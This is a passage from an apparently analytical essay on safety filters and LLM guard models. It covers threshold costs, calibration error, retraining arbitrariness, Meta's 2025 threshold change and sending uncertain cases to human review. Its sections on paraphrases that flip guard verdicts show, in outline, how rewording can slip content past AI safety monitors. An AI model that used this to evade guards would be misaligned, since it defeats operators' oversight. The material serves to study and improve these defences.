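A badly placed threshold can be worse than no filter. Of Hu's six models, OLMo-2-7B raised the fewest false alarms, flagging 9.8% of harmless texts and missing 54.1% of harmful ones. In 100,000 requests with 1,000 harmful ones, those rates would mean about 9,700 false blocks and 541 missed harms. If a false block costs 1 and a missed harm costs 9, the total cost would be about 14,600, compared with 9,000 for allowing everything. The other five models would do worse than OLMo, though GPT-4.1-mini, which Hu tested for comparison, would come to about 7,900. Hu's harmless texts include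 many chosen because they look harmful, so false blocks would probably be fewer on ordinary traffic. A filter that uses a calibrated score and a threshold of 0.10 could not do worse in expectation than no filter, because it blocks only when blocking has the lower expected cost.

Despite this objection, the operator only needs to know which score corresponds to a 10% chance of harm, so the rest of the scale doesn't have to be calibrated. Elkan makes this point about naive Bayes classifiers, an older type of model whose probabilities are too extreme but which tend to rank inputs correctly. He recommends finding the threshold by experiment. For a filter, this means labelling a sample of live inputs at several scores and placing the threshold where about one in ten is harmful. Around 400 labels near one score are enough to estimate a 10% rate to within about 3 percentage points. People still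 have to label the inputs, and the operator has to repeat the process when the traffic or the model changes.

### When the costs differ or people dispute them

A threat of violence and an insult do different amounts of harm, so one cost ratio can't suit both. The formula still works if the operator applies it to each case separately. In Elkan's credit card example, approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank the whole amount, and approving a genuine one earns it 2%. Refusing a genuine payment costs $20 because it annoys the customer, and refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20 because it may prevent further fraud. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $20 payment if the chance of fraud is at least 34%, a $100 payment if it is at least 15%, and a $1,000 payment if it is at least 4%.

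A bank knows the size of each payment, but a safety filter usually has no such figure for harm, and its risk score is a poor substitute. *BingoGuard* (2025) compared guard models' scores with the severity of harmful responses. Llama Guard 3 gave an average probability of over 0.9 to "unsafe" at every severity level, and the average did not rise steadily with severity. A high score from such a model means the content probably breaks a rule, but it is little help in estimating how much damage the content would do.

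Operators therefore often set thresholds by category. Amazon's cloud service, AWS, sells a filter called Bedrock Guardrails, which rates how likely each input is to be harmful (none, low, medium or high) in each of six categories. The customer chooses a filter strength for each category, and AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists the effect of each setting.

| Filter strength | Confidence levels blocked | Confidence levels allowed |
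|---|---|---|
| None | No filtering | None, low, medium, high |
| Low | High | None, low, medium |
| Medium | Medium, high | None, low |
| High | Low, medium, high | None |

A higher filter strength means a lower threshold, so "high" strength blocks even content that the filter rates as harmful with low confidence. Customers can set different strengths for users' prompts and the model's responses, according to AWS's *Block harmful words and conversations with content filters*. A shop's assistant could block insults at medium confidence or above and violent content at low confidence or above.

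AWS describes the confidence levels in words, not probabilities. A customer who has worked out a threshold of 0.10 must choose the nearest of three cut-offs without knowing which probabilities they correspond to. The customer can estimate these by using the "detect" option, which reports harmful content without blocking it, and labelling a sample from each level before choosing a strength.

People also disagree about how bad each error is. Suppose one group thinks a missed harm is 4 times as bad as a false block, and another thinks it is 19 times as bad. Their thresholds are 0.20 and 0.05, so they disagree only about inputs that score between the two. Supporters of a single threshold can add that human review doesn't avoid the dispute, since each reviewer also has to decide how much doubt justifies a block. But if much of the traffic scores in that range, the choice of ratio decides many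 cases, and calibration can't show which ratio is right.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

Expected cost is an average, but a person whose post the filter removes may reasonably ask why a similar post stayed up. Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, showed how much these decisions can depend on chance. They trained the same small toxicity classifier 40 times, changing only the random seed, a number that sets the starting values of the final layer and the order of the training examples. They kept the 35 versions about as accurate as a published reference model and compared their decisions on four datasets.

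At least two of the 35 models disagreed on 34.2% of the texts. For the 16 versions kept of a second classifier, the figure was 23.9%. The models disagreed more often on texts that also divided human annotators, but they disagreed on some that the annotators had labelled unanimously. They also disagreed more often on texts attacking LGBTQ people (35%) than on misogynist or misandrist texts (about 30%).

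Gomez and colleagues overstate the disagreement when they compare the 34% to cases that a judge decides by flipping a coin. A text counts toward that figure even if only one of the 35 models classifies it differently from the rest, so adding models can raise the figure but never lower it. On average, two models disagreed on 8.3% of texts. Gomez and colleagues estimate that about 14% of the models were in the minority on a typical contested text.

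The models also shared most of their errors. The reference model was 83.4% accurate on ToxiGen, and pairs of retrained models disagreed on 6.8% of that dataset. If the retrained models were as accurate as the reference model, both models in a pair would be wrong on about 13% of texts, and only one would be wrong on 6.8%. Swapping one for the other would therefore leave about four in five errors in place. This supports the view that an operator who wants to reduce harm should look at errors in general before flips.

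These classifiers are old, and the reference model was right on only 58% to 68% of texts in the other three datasets. Two models with error rates of 3% can't disagree on more than 6% of cases, so this kind of chance can affect fewer decisions when models are more accurate. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), a study of medical models, found that higher-capacity models disagreed less because they were more accurate. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) found that similarly accurate models of prisoners' risk of reoffending disagreed far less than the theoretical maximum.

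Current commercial systems may still differ for reasons other than chance. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) compared seven moderation systems on statements about 125 groups and found systematic differences in what they counted as harmful. The Annenberg School for Communication, where both researchers work, gives the example of a compliment that contains a slur. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's moderation service treated such sentences as harmful, while other systems seemed to judge them by their positive sentiment. These systems apply different rules, so training each model to match its own labels more accurately would not remove the disagreement.

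Defenders of a single threshold can argue that any yes-or-no rule treats some nearly identical cases differently, and that a user faces only the deployed model, whatever another model might have decided. This argument is reasonable for two posts that score 0.09 and 0.11. It is weaker for two wordings of the same post that score 0.02 and 0.90, because the filter then treats them differently even though they pose the same risk.

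The recidivism study suggests giving each person the lowest risk that any of the similarly accurate models assigns. A filter that followed this rule would block only what every model blocks. Nobody would lose a post because of an unlucky choice of model, but the filter would miss more harm, much as it would with a higher threshold.

### Meta's higher thresholds

Meta made a large change of this kind in January 2025, when its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that its filters would require much higher confidence before removing content. He called this a trade-off in which the filters would catch less, in remarks quoted by the blog Truth on the Market (2025).

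Meta estimated that one or two of every ten removals it made in December 2024 were mistakes. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) reports that enforcement mistakes in the US fell by half within a quarter, and Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) reports that they had fallen by more than 75% since Meta began its effort to reduce them. By the third quarter, precision worldwide was over 90% on Facebook and over 87% on Instagram. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) reports precision of about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026.

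Mistakes fell partly because Meta removed less content. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports that spam removals on Facebook halved, from 730 million at the end of 2024 to 366 million in early 2025. If the share of removals that were mistakes fell from 15% to 10% and total removals stayed the same, mistakes would fall by a third. A 75% cut in mistakes would also require about 60% fewer removals. This comparison is rough, because the 75% figure covers the United States and the 15% and 10% figures cover the world. Social Media Today also argues that mistakes fell partly because Meta removed less, and points to a fall in the share of bullying that Meta's systems found before users reported it.

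The other side of the trade-off should appear in prevalence, the share of content views that are of violating material. Meta has repeatedly reported that prevalence was consistent across most problem areas, but the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook roughly tripled over six quarters.

| Quarter | Prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook | Meta's explanation of the change |
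|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Q1 2025 | about 0.09% | More such content shared, and the effort to reduce mistakes |
| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new reviewer training, which changed how samples are labelled |
| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjusted detection technology |
| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

The new approach is a cause of the rise in only the first of these explanations. The change in labelling also makes it hard to compare figures from before and after it. Bullying on Facebook rose slightly in the first quarter of 2025, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%. Adult nudity there fell from 0.10–0.11% at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% by mid-2026, after Meta deployed language models to find more of it.

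These figures can't isolate the effect of the thresholds. Meta also switched off some error-prone systems, required several layers of review for some removals, and began waiting for user reports before acting on less severe violations. It also changed its rules, and SMEX, a digital rights organisation, argues that stable prevalence may mislead because the changes affected how Meta assesses and reports violations. The figures are consistent with a large fall in mistakes and a modest rise in missed harm, but they don't establish the size of that rise.

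With automation on this scale, a single fault can also cause many wrong decisions. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) discloses that a bug briefly more than doubled the number of false positives in late 2025.

### Blocking or allowing borderline inputs by default

An operator with a calibrated score and agreed error costs needs no separate rule for borderline inputs, because the threshold already covers them. A default matters when the operator can't tell which side of the right threshold an input falls on, because the costs are uncertain or the filter gives only a coarse rating such as AWS's "medium".

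The value of blocking a request depends partly on whether the user tries again. Under the noise model with $\sigma = 0.4$, a harmful request that scores 0.12 against a threshold of 0.10 has a 30% chance of passing after one rewording and a 97% chance of passing at least once in ten independent attempts. Second attempts are also more likely to be harmful if users with harmful aims retry more often. Suppose that all of them try again after a block, but only a third of harmless users do. At a score of 0.12, the share of harmful requests then rises from 12% on the first attempt to 29% on the second, and the loss from wrongly allowing a request rises from 0.20 to 1.9. A filter that scores each message separately does not account for the earlier block, but an operator could lower the threshold for a user's next few messages after one.

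One argument for allowing borderline inputs by default is that most of them are harmless in ordinary traffic, and blocking them can silence people who are talking about their own lives. In Hu's test, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B both flagged a sentence about how hard and freeing it was to come out to one's parents. Users who give up after a block may never appeal, so the operator can easily underestimate the harm from wrongful blocks.

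Whether there is a stronger case for blocking or allowing depends on which mistake the operator can still undo. A platform can take down a post after a report, limiting the damage from allowing it, and Meta now relies on this for less severe violations. A chatbot can't take back instructions for a weapon once the user has read them. An AI agent that deletes a customer's database may do permanent damage, while a wrongful block delays the customer.

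## Making the score stable and calibrated

Rewording a request without changing its meaning gives the filter no new information about how harmful the request is, so if the score changes, at least one of the two scores is wrong. On this view, most borderline flips are faults in the score, and developers should fix them before debating thresholds or hiring reviewers. They can train the filter to give similar scores to all wordings of the same content, and they can calibrate the scores.

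Hu found a clear case of a faulty score in a test where models answered "(A)" to flag a text and "(B)" to leave it alone. Given short descriptions of right and wrong actions, OLMo-2-7B missed 80% of the wrong actions and flagged 3% of the right ones. When Hu swapped the two letters, the model missed 2% of the wrong actions and flagged 73% of the right ones.

### Training on paraphrases

Pinneri and Louizos developed a training method that needs no human labels. It has four steps.

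1. A small language model paraphrases each chatbot answer and checks the paraphrases for changes in meaning, as in the flip tests.
2. The guard scores the original and the remaining paraphrases, and a filter selects sets for training, partly by how much their scores vary.
3. A formula turns the scores in each set into one common target.
4. Training adjusts the guard to bring every score in the set closer to the target.

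If $s_i$ is the score of wording $i$ and $\hat{s}$ is the target, the penalty that training reduces is the average distance between them:

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |s_i - \hat{s}|$$

Training changes only a small set of added weights, and each run fits on a single graphics card.

Pinneri and Louizos use what they call a skew-aware target instead of the more obvious choice, the mean of the scores. They convert the scores to log-odds and check whether the scores spread further on one side of the median than on the other. If some wordings look much safer than the rest, the target is about the 75th percentile of the risk scores, close to the riskier majority. If some look much riskier, it is about the 25th percentile, close to the safer majority. If the scores are roughly symmetric, it is about the 60th percentile, slightly on the cautious side.

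Suppose five wordings of a harmful answer have risk scores of 0.80, 0.78, 0.75, 0.30 and 0.05. Their mean is 0.54, so training towards the mean would pull the three high scores down almost to the threshold. The skew-aware target is 0.78, so training mostly raises the two low scores.

Training towards the mean pushed scores towards "safe", and some guards no longer gave any answer a risk score of 0.75 or above. Among answers that scored between 0.25 and 0.75, 14% flipped in the larger guards and 3% in the smaller ones, compared with 29% and 32% under the skew-aware target. But accuracy on BeaverTails, a set of chatbot answers that people labelled as safe or harmful, fell by about 1% with the mean and rose by 2% to 3% with the skew-aware target. The penalty contains no labels, so a guard could reduce it to zero by giving every answer the same score, which would eliminate flips but make the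 guard useless as a filter.

### What the training changed

The table shows results before and after training with the skew-aware target. As before, the average flip rate gives the three score ranges equal weight. The last column covers only the answers that the guards pass, which are those with a risk score of up to 0.5.

| Guard model | Average flip rate | Accuracy on BeaverTails | Flip rate among passed answers |
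|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 44.5% → 24.7% | 72.5% → 74.5% | 0.5% → 1.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 50.9% → 18.2% | 68.7% → 72.0% | 1.3% → 2.9% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 27.9% → 9.1% | 80.8% → 82.9% | 1.5% → 2.3% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 28.4% → 15.2% | 79.9% → 79.8% | 4.3% → 3.6% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 29.8% → 15.7% | 47.7% → 49.1% | 1.1% → 1.8% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 35.0% → 6.5% | 48.0% → 49.1% | 0.8% → 3.6% |

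After training, the average flip rate fell by 45% to 81%. But flips became more common among passed answers in five of the six guards, and passed answers probably make up the great majority of all answers. For Llama Guard 3 8B, 1.6% of passed answers and 50% of blocked ones flipped after training, so the overall flip rate was at least 1.6%. If the earlier estimate of about 1% overall before training is right, this guard's decisions became less stable overall.

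A likely reason is that the guards became stricter, which moved more answers close to the threshold. Llama Guard 3 8B originally gave a risk score of only 0.13 to a recommendation to separate "mentally challenged individuals" from society. After training it gave 0.75, a clear improvement. But its score for the harmless sentence "Prevent any unauthorized access" also rose, from 0.10 to 0.56, so the guard now blocks it. The score for the supposed equivalent, "Don't let anyone in", rose from 0.79 to 0.88. If the equivalence check lets through pairs like this one, the training teaches the guard to ignore real differences. A stricter check, which accepted only pairs that the checking model rated at least 95% likely to be equivalent, raised precision from 64% to 83% but found only 15% of the equivalent pairs.

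Many flips also remain between 0.25 and 0.75. The 29% figure for the larger guards may be too low, because the three models' separate results average about 40% (61% for Llama Guard, 42% for ShieldGemma and 16% for Granite Guardian).

Accuracy rose by 1.6 percentage points on average. Pinneri and Louizos argue that redistributing probabilities alone could not have produced this gain, so the guards must represent the content differently. But they kept the threshold at 0.5 throughout, and a stricter guard catches more harm at the same threshold. Lowering the threshold for the original guards might have raised accuracy as much. ShieldGemma's accuracy stayed below 50%, although its 2B version had the largest fall in average flip rate.

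### Unfamiliar styles

Pinneri and Louizos report that the gains carry over to styles absent from the training. They tested this with the same four styles as before, including legalese and pirate talk. The table shows the share of answers that flipped, before and after training.

| Guard model | Risk score up to 0.25 | Between 0.25 and 0.75 | 0.75 and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 6.5% → 10.0% | 84.2% → 74.6% | 58.3% → 37.0% |
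| Llama Guard 3 1B | 13.3% → 17.0% | 91.3% → 82.3% | 84.9% → 27.3% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 18.9% → 26.9% | 68.9% → 72.0% | 20.0% → 16.7% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 49.4% → 30.3% | 88.1% → 78.4% | 27.3% → 16.7% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 9.7% → 4.0% | 84.4% → 56.0% | 42.3% → 18.2% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 11.5% → 10.2% | 90.7% → 56.3% | 54.6% → 25.0% |

The claim holds in 14 of the table's 18 cells, where flip rates fell. Three of the four increases are in the low-risk column, which probably contains most of the answers. Granite Guardian 3.1 8B flipped more often in both the low and middle ranges. Every guard still flipped on more than half the answers in the middle range.

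Recent guards may need this repair less. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) tested guards that check the actions of AI agents and found that rewording an instruction in English raised the flip rate at most 1.4 percentage points above that of a placebo condition. In most of the guards, heavier rewording flipped no more verdicts than light rewording. Polite, wordy phrasing did affect false positive rates, lowering the rate by 4.8 points in Nemotron 3 Nano 4B and raising it by 3.0 points in Qwen 3.5 9B. The paper's flip rates are not directly comparable with those of Pinneri and Louizos, which are for whole sets of paraphrased chatbot answers.

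### Measuring calibration

Even a perfectly stable score can be miscalibrated. For $N$ decisions in $M$ confidence bins, with $n_m$ decisions in bin $m$, the formula for expected calibration error (ECE) is

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\right|$$

Suppose a filter makes 100 decisions, 60 at 95% confidence and 40 at 65%. It is right on 48 of the 60 (80%) and 24 of the 40 (60%). The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 15 and 5 percentage points, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5 = 11 percentage points.

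A filter can have a low ECE and still be poor at separating harmful inputs from harmless ones. If half the inputs in a test are harmful, a filter that scores every input 0.5 has an ECE of zero but doesn't separate them at all. In Hu's comparison, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest ECE of the five ranked models, although it missed over half of the harmful texts. The overall ECE also doesn't show whether the error is mostly on harmful or harmless texts. Llama-3.1-8B flagged almost everything, so its ECE was 3% on harmful texts and 73% on harmless ones.

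### Temperature scaling

The standard correction for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which divides every log-odds by a constant $T$:

$$\ln\frac{s'}{1-s'} = \frac{1}{T}\,\ln\frac{s}{1-s}$$

This $T$ is separate from the temperature that controls how a language model samples words. A developer chooses the value that best fits a set of labelled examples. Values above 1 pull scores towards 0.5. In the example, $T = 2$ turns a confidence of 95% into 81% and 65% into 58%. The ECE falls from 11% to about 2%, but the filter still makes the same 28 mistakes.

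The same is true of any rescaling that preserves the order of the scores. If $g$ is an increasing function, then $s \ge t$ exactly when $g(s) \ge g(t)$, so an operator who replaces each score $s$ with $g(s)$ and the threshold $t$ with $g(t)$ blocks the same inputs as before. With $T = 2$, a threshold of 0.9 becomes 0.75, and a request that scored 0.95 now scores 0.81, which is still above the threshold. If the operator leaves the threshold at 0.9, this request passes, but that has the same effect as raising the original threshold to 0.988.

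Rescaling is still useful for choosing a threshold, because the cost formula assumes calibrated scores.

Temperature scaling does not reduce flips, although Pinneri and Louizos suggest it for this purpose when an operator cannot retrain the guard. In their results, flip rates on each side of 0.5 were identical before and after scaling in all six guards. The average flip rate of ShieldGemma 2B still fell from 35% to 1%, further than training had reduced it, because scaling moved answers between score ranges without changing any decisions. With $T = 5$, an answer with a risk score of 0.03 moves to 0.33, so many stable answers enter the middle range and dilute the flips there. Training also moves answers between ranges, so part of the fall in the average flip rate after training may have the same cause.

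*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains that a related method, Platt scaling, multiplies the log-odds by a factor and adds a constant. It too normally preserves the order of the scores, but adding a constant changes decisions if the threshold stays the same.

Contextual calibration, which Liu and colleagues tested on guards, also adds a constant, but it needs no labelled examples. The developer gives the guard a single space as the message and treats any lean towards "safe" or "unsafe" as bias. For a guard with two labels and a threshold of 0.5, cancelling this lean means moving the threshold to the blank message's score. Aegis-Guard-Defensive gave the blank message a risk score of 0.71, so after the correction it would block only inputs scoring above 0.71. Its average ECE on prompts fell slightly, from 22.7% to 21.7%. WildGuard gave the blank message a risk score of 0.005.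 Moving the threshold that low would make it block almost anything, and its ECE on prompts rose from 14.4% to 24.1%.

### How well calibrated guards are

In 2024, Liu and colleagues tested nine guard models on 12 datasets and found that each had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of at least 11%. Calibration was particularly poor on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. WildGuard had an F1 score of 92.8% on these prompts but an ECE of 34.9%.

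Two later studies, one by Hu and the other by Lek, Mălan and colleagues (*Safety Reconstructed*, 2026), cover some of the same guards and several newer ones. The table gives the average ECE in each study.

| Guard model | Liu and colleagues, prompts | Liu and colleagues, answers | Hu | Lek and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1% | 24.0% | 15.5% | 9.5% |
| WildGuard | 14.4% | 18.8% | 9.2% | 10.9% |
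| ShieldGemma 9B | not tested | not tested | 17.8% | 11.9% |
| Llama Guard 4 | not tested | not tested | not tested | 12.7% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | not tested | not tested | not tested | 13.8% |

The columns use different datasets, so a lower figure in a later study does not mean that a guard improved. In the last column, the newer Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard are less well calibrated than Llama Guard 3. A single guard's calibration also varies widely between datasets. Qwen3Guard 8B had an ECE of 3% on one set of answers and 27% on one set of prompts, so a published average is a poor guide to how well calibrated a guard will be on an operator's own traffic.

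For the same reason, temperature scaling works best when the developer fits it to examples that resemble the live inputs. Hu fitted a constant for each of six general-purpose models on half of the test items, and ECE on the other half fell by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. Liu and colleagues fitted theirs on one small set of prompts and used it on every other dataset. Average ECE fell by at most 2.2 percentage points on prompts, and for one guard it rose from 11.4% to 14.5% on answers.

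Training for consistency had a mixed effect on calibration in Pinneri and Louizos's study. On BeaverTails, expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 26% to 18% for Llama Guard 3 8B and from 28% to 19% for the 1B version. For Granite Guardian, which began with the best calibration, ECE rose from 9% to 13% in the 8B version and from 5% to 9% in the 2B version. Adding temperature scaling after training gave the lowest ECE for five of the six guards. The sixth, Granite Guardian 3.1 2B, had its lowest ECE without either the training or the scaling.

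Lek and colleagues changed how the guard computes its score. Their LLaDA-Guard hides some of the words in a text and predicts them twice, once assuming the text is safe and once assuming it is unsafe. The score depends on which assumption gives better predictions. LLaDA-Guard's average expected calibration error (ECE) of 8.8% was the lowest of the 13 guards they tested.

They also tested whether guards judge an answer by its own content. They paired each of 250 safe answers with a safe prompt and then with an unsafe one. With the unsafe prompt, the share of answers classified as unsafe rose by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard, 31 for WildGuard and 6 for LLaDA-Guard. It did not rise for ShieldGemma, probably because ShieldGemma uses a separate template for judging answers. Changing the template may be an easier way to fix this kind of instability than changing the model.

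### Averaging over several rewordings

An operator who can't retrain a guard can have it score several versions of each input and combine the scores, which is called test-time augmentation. *Improved Text Classification via Test-Time Augmentation* (2022) takes a simple average of the logits for the original and its altered versions. In *Improving Black-box Robustness with In-Context Rewriting* (2024), a language model writes the new versions, and the classifier stays unchanged.

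The noise model from earlier can roughly estimate the benefit of averaging the log-odds of a request and three rewordings. If the four scores vary independently, their average has half the standard deviation of a single score. The phone request's chance of flipping falls from 11% to 0.6%, and the flip rate across all traffic falls from 1.6% to 0.8%. In practice, the scores will be correlated because the rewordings share some of the wording or structure that affects the original's score. If the correlation between any two scores is 0.5, the phone request still flips about 6% of the time, and the flip rate across all traffic falls only to about 1.3%.

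Averaging can also correct an outlying score. The refusal "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" had a risk score of 0.59. If three rewordings each scored 0.02, the average log-odds would correspond to a score of about 0.06, and the refusal would pass. But if a guard flags a harmful request in only one of four wordings, averaging can overturn the one correct verdict. Training the guard towards the mean carries a similar risk.

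This example needs four guard runs per input instead of one, plus three rewordings. Rewriting may take more compute than scoring, because the language model has to write whole sentences while many guards need to produce only one token. It also delays scoring the new versions. The rewriting model might refuse to repeat a harmful request, or might tone it down, which would lower the average score. *Test-Time Augmentation for LLMs* (2026) notes that earlier work found smaller gains from this method in text classification than in image recognition.

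### Inputs that are ambiguous to people

Better scores can't settle cases where people disagree on the right decision. If half of a group of careful readers would call a statement harmful, a score near 0.5 fairly summarizes their views, and a well-trained guard should give every wording of the statement a similar score. Published tests provide little evidence about such cases because their designers often remove them. Hu used ToxiGen statements that people had rated for toxicity from 1 to 5, and left out all those rated 3.

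With a threshold of 0.5, these inputs remain easy to flip even if the score becomes much more stable. Suppose training reduced $\sigma$ from 0.4 to 0.04. For a request that scores 0.51, the chance that one rewording flips the decision would fall from 46% to 16%.

Some requests are ambiguous because the text leaves out a fact needed to judge them. A guard that receives only the text of the phone request has to give the phone's owner and a thief the same score.

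## Sending uncertain cases to human reviewers

In the third view, the filter can also leave such a case undecided and pass it to a person. As calculated earlier, a correct review reduces the loss from errors most when the case is near the threshold.

### Chow's reject rule

Under the standard rule for when a machine should decline to decide, a system should reject a case when the expected loss from its best guess exceeds the loss assigned to rejecting it (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021, *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*). In the 1950s, C. K. Chow studied when a character recognition system should reject a character instead of naming it. Chow's 1970 paper on the trade-off between errors and rejections gave the rule its usual form.

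For a filter, rejecting a case means sending it to review. Let $p$ be the probability that an input is harmful, and suppose that either kind of error costs 1 and a review costs $c$. The rule becomes

$$\text{action} = \begin{cases} \text{allow} & \text{if } p < c \\ \text{review} & \text{if } c \le p \le 1-c \\ \text{block} & \text{if } p > 1-c \end{cases}$$

If a review counts as a loss of 0.2, the review band runs from 0.2 to 0.8. If it counts as a loss of more than 0.5, the band disappears, because the filter's best guess never has an expected loss above 0.5.

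The filter's score has to be calibrated only around the two ends of the band sent to human review, much as a filter with a single threshold needs calibration only around that threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that once $p$ is known to be above 0.8, it makes no difference whether it is 0.88 or 0.96.

Chow's rule also limits how many cases a calibrated filter can send to review. Suppose the filter reviews every case in which its confidence is below $t$. Each of those cases has more than a $1-t$ chance of being an error if the filter decides it alone. Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, use this to show that

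$$\text{review rate} \le \frac{\text{error rate without review}}{1-t}$$

A calibrated filter that is wrong on 2% of its inputs can have a confidence below 0.9 on at most 20% of them. If many more inputs fall below 0.9, the filter is underconfident.

### Coverage and selective risk

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, describe such a system by two numbers. Coverage is the share of cases that the system decides itself, so the review rate is 1 minus the coverage. Selective risk is the average loss on those cases. If $g(x)$ is 1 when the filter decides input $x$ and 0 when it sends the input to review, then

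$$\text{coverage} = E[g(x)], \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{E[\text{loss}(x)\,g(x)]}{E[g(x)]}$$

The filter in the first example made 2,080 errors on 100,000 requests. Suppose that its operator sends the 5,000 requests nearest the threshold to review, and that these include 1,130 of the errors. The filter decides the other 95,000 and gets 950 wrong. Its coverage is 95% and its selective risk, counting each error as 1, is 1%.

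Selective risk leaves out the reviewers' own mistakes. If they get 10% of their 5,000 cases wrong, the whole system makes 1,450 errors. The filter alone would have been wrong on 22.6% of those cases, so reviewers who erred more often than that would increase total errors, while the selective risk stayed at 1%.

El-Yaniv and Wiener also asked whether a system could decide some cases with no errors. Their strategy keeps every candidate classifier that fits the training data perfectly, and decides an input only if all of them agree. This works if one of the candidates is always right. With a finite set of candidates, the share of rejected inputs shrinks towards zero as the training data grows. With infinitely many candidates, even simple linear ones, a system that guarantees zero errors would have to reject everything for some distributions of inputs. In moderation, people disagree about the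 labels, so no candidate is always right and an operator has to accept some selective risk.

Many operators can't measure the burden of a review and the harm of a missed threat in the same units. They can instead limit selective risk and maximise coverage, or limit the review rate and minimise selective risk. Franc and colleagues prove that both problems have the same kind of solution as Chow's problem. The operator ranks cases by the expected loss of the best automatic decision and sends those above a cut-off to human reviewers.

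An operator who wants errors in at most 1% of automatic decisions doesn't have to review every case with more than a 1% chance of error. If the filter decides 90,000 requests with a 0.2% chance of error each and 10,000 with an 8% chance each, its overall error rate will be 0.98%.

The rule sometimes requires choosing at random among cases exactly at the cut-off. Suppose an operator has capacity for 1,000 reviews, and a filter with coarse ratings puts 600 cases above the cut-off and 800 exactly on it. The operator's best option is to review the 600 and a random half of the 800. Two identical posts may then get different treatment, which is the kind of arbitrariness review is often meant to prevent.

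### Spending a limited number of reviews

Muric and Minton work out where a fixed number of reviews would prevent the most errors, assuming calibrated scores and reviewers who are always right. The filter blocks above 0.5 and allows below it, so its chance of error on an input with score $p$ is $\min(p, 1-p)$, which a review reduces to zero. Reviewing 100 inputs that score 0.5 prevents 50 errors on average, while reviewing 100 that score 0.9 prevents 10. The operator should therefore start at 0.5 and widen the review band equally in both directions until the reviews run out.

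By the same formula, each widening of the band helps less, because the cases it adds are ones the filter was more likely to get right. Muric and Minton applied their method to scores from their own system, which matches duplicate records. The expected F1 score passed 0.985 with fewer than 3% of pairs under review, and approached 0.99 with fewer than 5%. They calculated these figures from the scores because they had no labels for the pairs, so an overconfident system would produce figures just as high.

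Reviewing the scores nearest 0.5 is best only if all errors count the same. This result comes from Muric and Minton's alternative formula, which counts all correct decisions. Their main formula counts only correctly identified positive cases, so a filter could maximise it by blocking everything. They also note that the band of scores to review moves if the operator wants the highest F1 score, because the best single threshold is then half that score, so never above 0.5.

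With the earlier losses of 1 for a false block and 9 for a missed harm, a perfect review is worth $\min(9p, 1-p)$ before subtracting the cost of the review. This value peaks at 0.9 when $p = 0.10$ and falls to 0.5 when $p = 0.50$. An operator who can review only a few cases should therefore use those reviews on cases with $p$ near 0.10. A review should be worth the same at both ends of the review band, so a band that starts at 0.05 should end at 0.55, since a review is worth 0.45 at each.

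The volume of content limits how wide any band can be. On a platform where users post 100 billion pieces of content in three months, a band that caught only one in a thousand would send reviewers 100 million cases. Reviewing them at two minutes each would take about 7,000 people working full time.

### Unequal costs and reviewers who make mistakes

Suppose a review carries a loss of 0.3, again in units of one false block. If the reviewer is always right, review is better than allowing when $9p > 0.3$ and better than blocking when $1-p > 0.3$. Review therefore has the lowest expected loss for $p$ between about 0.03 and 0.70.

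A reviewer who is wrong with probability $r$, on harmful and harmless inputs alike, adds the cost of those mistakes:

$$\text{expected cost of review} = c + r\,[\,p\,c_{FN} + (1-p)\,c_{FP}\,]$$

With $r = 0.1$, the expected loss from review is $0.4 + 0.8p$. The lower end of the band is where this equals the expected loss from allowing, $9p$, and the upper end is where it equals the expected loss from blocking, $1-p$. The table shows both ends for three reviewers. Its last two columns assume, for illustration, a constant traffic density of 0.05 per unit of log-odds throughout the band, as in the earlier examples. The saving is net of the cost of review and is in units of one false block.

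| Reviewer's error rate | Review if $p$ is between | Reviews per 100,000 inputs | Saving per 100,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.03 and 0.70 | 21,100 | 6,600 |
| 10% | 0.05 and 0.33 | 11,400 | 2,500 |
| 30% | 0.09 and 0.12 | 1,400 | 40 |

A reviewer error rate of 10% removes more than half of the saving from review, and a rate of 30% removes nearly all of it. At one in three, there is no longer any band of scores worth sending to review.

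The upper end moves most because a reviewer who overturns a block may let harm through. At $p = 0.50$, blocking is wrong half the time, so its expected cost is 0.50. Sending the case to a reviewer who errs 10% of the time has an expected cost of 0.80. The reviewer makes a fifth as many mistakes, but half of them are missed harms that cost 9 each, and the review itself costs 0.3. If the phone request's score of 0.62 is a calibrated probability, the filter should send the request to review if the reviewer is perfect, but block it outright if the reviewer errs 10% of the time.

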